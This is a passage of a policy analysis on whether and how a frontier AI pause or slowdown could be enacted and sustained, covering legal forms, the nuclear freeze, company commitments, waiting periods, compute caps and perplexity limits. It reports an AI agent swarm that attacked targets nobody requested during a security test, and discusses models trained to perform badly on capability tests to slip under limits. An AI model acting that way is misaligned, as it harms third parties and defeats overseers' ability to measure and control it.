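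Rich people would bear most of the direct loss from a pause, since the wealthiest tenth of households own nearly nine tenths of American-held shares. Construction workers, chip designers and towns counting on property taxes from a data center would lose income too. Utilities that had built power plants for data centers might try to recover the cost from their other customers, and higher bills are one reason people turned against data centers.

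A president would feel this pressure at once. In April 2025, Trump suspended most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them, as share and bond prices fell. An AI pause would probably face its first serious political test within days, well before anyone could show a benefit.

### Two years under one president

| Date | Event | Left of the two-year window | Left of the three-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
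| January 3, 2027 | New Congress, with Democratic majorities in both houses | 24 months | 36 months |
| Early 2028 | Presidential primaries begin | About 11 months | About 23 months |
| November 7, 2028 | Presidential election | Under 2 months | 14 months |
| January 20, 2029 | New president takes office | Closed | 11 months |

The next two years all fall within Trump's term. To start a pause by the end of 2028, supporters must persuade Trump or win the two-thirds majorities in both houses of Congress needed to override his veto. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so he has less to fear from voters in 2028 than the Republican who hopes to succeed him. That candidate might press him to act if AI became a larger issue in the primaries, or not to act if share prices were high.

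The three-year window adds eleven months of a new administration. A president who had campaigned for a pause could start a national one almost immediately, but a treaty would be much harder to finish. Barack Obama took office in January 2009 wanting a new arms treaty with Russia, and New START entered into force 25 months later. A president who took office in January 2029 and matched that pace would have a treaty in force in February 2031.

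A pause's prospects would also depend on whether it began at the end of the two-year window or the three-year one. If Trump ordered a pause on December 31, 2028, it would be only 20 days old when he left office, and its defenders would have no record of success to cite. A pause that began at the end of 2029 would have three years under the president who chose it.

### Which kind of pause outlasts a president?

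| Legal form | Needed to begin | How a later president could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president's signature, and authority under an existing law | Sign another order |
| Executive agreement with China | Consent of both governments | Withdraw, usually without asking Congress |
| Statute | Both houses and the president, or two thirds of both houses | Persuade Congress to repeal it, or fail to enforce it |
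| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Give notice and withdraw |

An executive order is the quickest way to impose a pause and the easiest to undo. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. Courts can also overturn an order. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. An order that stopped companies from training their own models would bring lawsuits too.

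Treaties are less permanent than they look. Presidents have generally claimed the power to leave them without the Senate, and courts have not stopped them. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019. But Congress can make leaving harder. A law passed in December 2023 forbids a president to withdraw from NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and Congress could protect a pause treaty in the same way.

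A statute is the best single choice for a pause that has to survive an election, because the Senate's 60-vote rule makes it as hard to repeal as to pass. Its weak point is enforcement, which a president can put off. In April 2024, Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see it banned. From January 2025, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, although the law stayed on the books. A statute on AI could reduce this danger by letting states or private citizens sue a company that broke the pause.

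An end date shifts the advantage to the pause's opponents. If a pause expires after two years unless Congress renews it, supporters have to find 60 senators again, while opponents only have to block a vote. A temporary pause is easier to agree on, so negotiators would be accepting a less durable pause to get a quicker agreement. They could instead have the pause continue until Congress votes to end it, with a compulsory vote every two years.

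### The nuclear freeze

American voters have called for a halt to a superpower arms race before. In April 1980, Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, published an appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That November, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts endorsed the idea, and it won in most of the towns there that Ronald Reagan carried.

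The nuclear freeze campaign grew quickly as Reagan built up the American arsenal and some officials talked about winning a nuclear war. On June 12, 1982, about a million people demonstrated in New York. That fall, voters in nine of the ten states with freeze resolutions on the ballot approved them. National polls regularly found support of around 70 percent, close to the figure for an AI pause now. Support for the freeze fell sharply when pollsters added that it might leave the Soviet Union ahead or let it cheat.

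The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a nuclear freeze resolution in August 1982, then passed one by 278 votes to 149 on May 4, 1983. Members had first weakened it with a clause that would let the freeze lapse if arms reductions did not follow. Even in its original form, the resolution would only have directed the president to seek a freeze in negotiations. Three weeks later, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate voted the freeze down in October. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported it, lost 49 states to Reagan.

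Forsberg's appeal for a nuclear freeze took 37 months to get through one house of Congress, a month longer than the three-year window. By then the campaign had about as much public support as a movement can expect, but it still had not won a freeze. The main obstacle was President Reagan's opposition. He also gave worried voters other things to support, opening talks on long-range weapons in 1982 and proposing a missile shield in 1983. Trump or a successor could blunt a campaign for an AI pause in the same way, by offering voluntary testing and talks with China.

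The freeze campaign did change policy. Reagan began to say that a nuclear war could not be won, and officials worried that Congress would stop paying for new weapons without arms talks. Congress eventually limited the MX to 50 missiles, half what Reagan had asked for. Historians disagree about how much credit the campaign deserves for the INF Treaty of 1987, because Gorbachev's concessions mattered at least as much.

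One part of the freeze became law in 1992, twelve years after Forsberg's appeal, when Congress halted American nuclear tests for nine months and restricted them afterward. President George H. W. Bush disliked the provision but signed the spending bill that contained it. Bill Clinton extended the halt, and no president carried out a nuclear test explosion for more than thirty years. When Congress voted, however, the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia had already stopped testing.

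Campaigners against AI can stop a data center from being built by winning a town vote, whereas the nuclear freeze movement's town votes stopped nothing. But an AI pause would cost investors a great deal of money, while a nuclear freeze would have saved the government money.

### How long would people put up with it?

Support could fade because the benefit of a successful pause is invisible. If no disaster comes, opponents will say there was never any danger, while the lost growth will appear in every quarter's figures. The COVID-19 pandemic shows how fast people can tire of a precaution. More than 40 states told residents to stay home in the spring of 2020, with strong public support at first. By early June most of those orders had ended, although the virus was still spreading. But the orders disrupted nearly everyone's daily life, and an AI pause would disrupt it less because most people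 would keep the chatbots and tools they already use.

The opposite view is that people will keep having reasons to want AI stopped. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41 percent of employed Americans worry about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, the same as five months earlier. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes toward AI worsened this year after improving for two years, and that they worsened most among young adults.

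But fear of job losses is an unreliable source of support for a pause. Companies would keep installing existing models, which can already do a lot of office work, so layoffs would continue. People who had supported the pause to protect their jobs might then decide that it had failed. Advocates would do better to promise only what a pause can achieve, or to combine it with help for workers, as Sanders's data center bill does.

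Some burdensome precautions have lasted for decades. Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour in January 1974 to save fuel during the Arab oil embargo. The embargo ended that March, but Congress made the limit permanent the next year and didn't repeal it until 1995. Drivers widely ignored it, which made it easier to tolerate. In 1976, California banned new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The ban was still in force in 2025 because the government had not done so. It was little burden for most of that time, since utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors anyway.

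Germany went through with its nuclear phase-out even after most of the public had turned against it. In 2011, a few months after the Fukushima accident, its parliament voted to close every nuclear plant by the end of 2022. Energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the government postponed the last closures by three and a half months. By April 2023, when the last three reactors shut down, 59 percent of Germans thought the decision was wrong. The law survived partly because the plants' owners had spent years preparing to close them and no longer wanted to keep them running.

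AI companies would spend a pause preparing to restart, and they would have the money to lobby for an early end. Public support for the pause would probably hold up in polls for two or three years, as support for the freeze did. Voters are more likely to stop paying attention first, and the companies would then care more than anyone else about the next vote in Congress.

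## What has the alarm of 2026 produced, and how much time does it buy?

The alarm over AI has so far produced promises from companies and the White House, but no American law yet limits how fast a company may advance frontier AI. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or stop frontier AI development. On November 30, 179 days later, it announced that it had delayed one of its own training runs by at least six weeks. Within about the same time after Chernobyl, governments had written a convention and brought it into force.

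### Six months of promises

Anthropic's June report, *When AI Builds Itself*, warned that within two years AI systems might design, train and improve their own successors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially, days earlier, to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. A leading company might welcome a rule that held its rivals back, but one seeking investors also has good reason not to tell them that development may have to stop. The same month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

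The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July and eventually gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the necessary tools. None of them promised to slow down. The AI Futures Project replied within about a week that the government could already require American companies to pace their development, with little setup time, though preparation would make this cheaper and more effective.

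Then, in an accident during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Mowshowitz reported in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as the details came out. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

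In September, Amodei argued for slowing down because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

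On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes it as morally binding and says the signatories did not rule out legislation. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

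Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR employees now had employee-like access. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with four outside groups, which it can also ask to delay publication. Embedded evaluators can tell the public things it would not otherwise learn. On November 5, METR reported that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) presented this finding alongside Amodei's calls to slow down. But METR had no power to make the company slow down.

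The announcements of November 30 went a little further. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model to secure its weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. No security incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused the launch of new frontier models, though its own researchers could still use them. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), so investors apparently did not expect these steps to cost much.

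The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
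| June 4 | Anthropic's call for an option to slow or stop | Nobody | Nobody |
| July | Employees' statement | Nobody | Nobody |
| September | Amodei's first essay | Anthropic, by its own promise to admit evaluators | METR |
| September 29 | White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | The companies' boards, internal and external auditors |
| November 30 | Anthropic's training delay, launch pause and 14-day wait | Anthropic, by its own decision | Embedded evaluators could |
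| November 30 | OpenAI's proposed limits | Nobody until laboratories agree | Undecided |

### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei is convinced that companies must "slow down enough" to handle AI safely, but considers pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His argument that authoritarian states must not build AI first counts against a pause by democracies alone, but much less against a verified pause that also binds China. He could oppose that kind of pause only by arguing that it is infeasible or would sacrifice too many of AI's benefits. His belief that developers can build AI safely matters more, because a company that didn't believe this would have to stop regardless of what its rivals did, and Amodei writes that Anthropic would do so.

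Amodei also expects Anthropic to improve the whole industry by example, in what he calls a race to the top. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which usually makes those companies more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that such a company draws its rivals into two races at once, one toward superintelligence and one toward safety practices that he considers far from adequate.

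The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long the safety work will take. Lifland reads him as thinking that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. The group does not believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them, so it wants many years of slowdown and therefore a deal with China. American companies' lead alone might give them enough time if Amodei's more hopeful view is right, but if Lifland is right, they would lose that lead long before they finished the work.

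Others think that slowing down does not address the danger. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometers an hour, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

### Why two weeks buys so little

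Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait than the one Anthropic has adopted. The required wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of each measure, and two of its researchers, Larsen and Dean, estimated the effect of a cap on research compute.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks later | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
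| 14-day wait, kept throughout | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capability research | About a year to the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid AI-driven progress |

The pretraining delay does so little because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks testing better methods and then use them in the run, so they recover most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since one company may lose much of its lead while the date when the industry reaches a given capability hardly changes.

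A waiting period has a similar weakness, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the extra speed programmers get from AI doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed in August, a team using models 14 days old would still get 94 percent of the extra speed available from the newest ones. A 60-day wait would leave 76 percent, and a 90-day wait 66 percent. The AI Futures Project's August proposal suggested a nine-month wait, which would leave 29 percent.

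A 14-day wait can delay the later milestone by four weeks, for two reasons. The delay grows as AI research speeds up, because a two-week-old model is then further behind the latest one. Each slower generation also delays the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even Häggström's deliberately generous estimate is only 84 days. It assumes that all progress stops during each wait and that six more generations separate takeoff from disaster.

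The estimates for the 60-to-90-day rule are also generous, because they assume that it takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Congress could hardly pass such a law that fast, and companies would argue over which improvements counted.

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment. By this estimate, his proposed law would provide less than half a year and Anthropic's experiment about a month. Under the August forecast for an Automated Coder, a two-year process for starting a pause had a 22 percent chance of finishing before one arrives. Delaying the Automated Coder by two weeks raises that chance to 23 percent, by two months to 25 percent, and by a year to 45 percent.

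These delays are also small compared with the uncertainty about AI progress. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents an alternative model in which AI improves slowly at judging whether an experimental result will be useful in practice. In that model, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything starting in February 2029. If that judgment improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the date moves up to June 2027. The 20-month difference is four times the longest delay expected from the waiting period.

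### Caps on research compute

A cap on research compute would delay progress more because it limits the experiments themselves. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that spends 64 percent of its compute on making AI more capable and 19 percent on serving customers. The paper's proposal would cap the first share at 15 percent from January 2027. The company would use the rest of its compute mainly to serve customers and study safety.

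A rough calculation suggests why this would take about a year to make up. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, 15 percent of it will equal 64 percent of today's total after log₂(64/15), or about 2.1, doublings, which takes nearly 13 months. A fixed percentage therefore delays growth in research compute without ending it. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to arrange something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

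A cap on research compute slows AI research at once, while a waiting period before companies can use new models has most of its effect later, when AI does more of the work. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates the cap as about as good or slightly better, and finds that a combination would be best. Combining them makes sense because each weakens the other's main loophole. Under a cap alone, companies would use their newest models to make scarce compute go further, and under a waiting period alone, they would still have all their chips.

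Amodei puts more weight on blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. The AI Futures Project was more sympathetic to this approach in August. It thought limits based on measured risk would ideally be best, because a constant cap gains most of its time early, when the time is worth less. Its example was a ceiling of about 1 percent existential risk per company per month. But nobody can yet measure such a risk reliably, while an auditor can count chips, and the group now prefers caps.

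Where the freed compute goes may matter as much as the delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute for safety research from capability research with taking it from customers. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. In one example, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and falls to 51 percent if compute is moved early from customers to safety research. Cutting capability research as well lowers it by at most one more percentage point under the rules Gan tested. This is a good reason not to treat delay as a goal in itself. But the result doesn't apply to a pause of many years, because the regulator in Gan's model must meet a deadline for every capability. A 51 percent chance of catastrophe is also still a strong reason to consider such a pause.

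Either kind of rule needs someone to check it. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an outside auditor would verify. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a waiting period requires this, because a company could otherwise run its newest model on unmonitored chips. The period also needs a clear starting date. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model. The company could use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ended.

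In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that basic logging would not stop companies determined to cheat, but estimate that extra measures could limit the accounting error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company reporting the permitted 15 percent might be using 21 percent. The hardest projects to classify would be those that improve both safety and capability, which Dean and Larsen would count as capability research.

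The American lead in chips makes such a cap easier to accept. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and argues that this matters more than a few months' lead in research. If American companies used 15 percent of their compute for capability research and Chinese companies used 64 percent of theirs, the American companies together would still have about twice as much for research. But that compute is split among competitors, while China's government could pool its companies' chips. A domestic cap would also slow Chinese companies somewhat, since they would have weaker American models to copy.

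### Measuring progress by prediction

Companies that agreed on a limit to AI's abilities would still have to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ]

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely choices. Better models have lower perplexity.

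This measure has advantages for a regulator. An auditor can calculate it as a single number, with little compute, during pretraining, and so could stop the run when it reached the limit. It also stays useful for longer than exam-style tests. Those stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly, but models can usually still get a little better at predicting text.

On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A company that had reached the limit could still use reinforcement learning, without more pretraining, to make its model better at programming or research, and Kaplan expects a perplexity limit to push companies in that direction. OpenAI's loss figures don't match the broader indexes of capability, which gives his objection some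 support.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. For example, a company could deliberately make its model predict the test text badly to appear under the limit. An auditor could keep the text secret and change it often. The auditor would also have to correct for differences in how companies divide text into tokens, since longer tokens are harder to predict.

Perplexity would therefore work better as one warning sign than as the only limit. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed tracking a broad capability index that includes some private tests. Companies could cheat on that too by training a model to do badly, but auditors might discover this by training the model further and checking for a sudden improvement. A compute cap avoids most of these disputes because it limits the resources for research instead of the results.

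### Why companies can't simply agree

Anthropic and OpenAI might break the law by agreeing to a limit. Amodei writes that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The main difficulty is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule deals between competitors to limit output illegal without asking whether they had good effects. A joint promise to delay better models closely resembles such a deal. Managers can go to prison for the worst violations, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

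Good intentions are a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled. AI companies that agreed to a pause would be delaying a danger instead of a remedy, but they would have to persuade a court that the difference mattered.

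Encouragement from the White House might not protect the companies from antitrust law either. In 1940, oil companies lost at the Supreme Court despite arguing that federal officials had known of and accepted their scheme to support gasoline prices. The same problem affects Alexander's fallback plan, in which the most careful companies would pause together shortly before superintelligence.

Each company may still decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did. Companies may also lobby together for a law that limits them all, and obeying such a law would not be a conspiracy. Congress could pass a narrow exemption for agreements on AI safety. The Defense Production Act may be a faster route, because it lets the president protect certain voluntary agreements for national defense. The government used it in August 2020, five months after declaring a COVID-19 emergency, to let companies coordinate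 medical supplies. It is uncertain whether the act would cover an agreement to develop something more slowly.

Antitrust law therefore gives the US government a decisive role even in voluntary pacing. It is a much smaller obstacle than verification or Chinese consent, because the government could remove it on its own. Until it does, companies face a real legal risk if they act together, and those that would rather not can use that risk as an excuse.

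### A step toward a pause, or a substitute for one?

Some of the new arrangements would be useful in a pause. Evaluators who already work inside a company would notice sooner if it resumed forbidden training. Inspectors find it hardest to tell research from serving customers, and logs that separate the two would help them do so. Lifland also values Anthropic's 14-day wait as practice for a pause. One of Amodei's principles for legislation would let the government block a company's internal training runs if they posed an unacceptable risk. A government could impose a pause by using this power against every frontier company at once, though Amodei intends it for particular cases under a defined procedure.

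The political effect is less encouraging. The accord let the White House announce action on AI safety on the same day senators blocked mandatory reviews. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that Trump also backed more data centers alongside the accord. Voluntary audits could draw support away from a pause, as Reagan's arms talks drew support away from the nuclear freeze.

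Many supporters of pacing want it because it is not a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) sees halting AI and resuming later in a worse position as a blunder, whereas pacing lets governments choose a speed. But Leicht warns that nobody has settled what pacing means, and that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if better ones are not ready. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. If the law only made the existing promises mandatory, companies would have to audit themselves more carefully but could develop AI as fast as before.

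So far, the commitments have served more as a substitute for a pause than as preparation for one. The companies have given evaluators access, but none has accepted an enforceable limit on research, and the one voluntary delay came from a company that rejects pausing. Verified compute accounts would do the most to change this, because the same system can enforce either a pause or a substitute for one. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would require companies to reserve a minimum share of their compute for customers, perhaps 70 percent. If the government raised that share to 100 percent, frontier training would stop.
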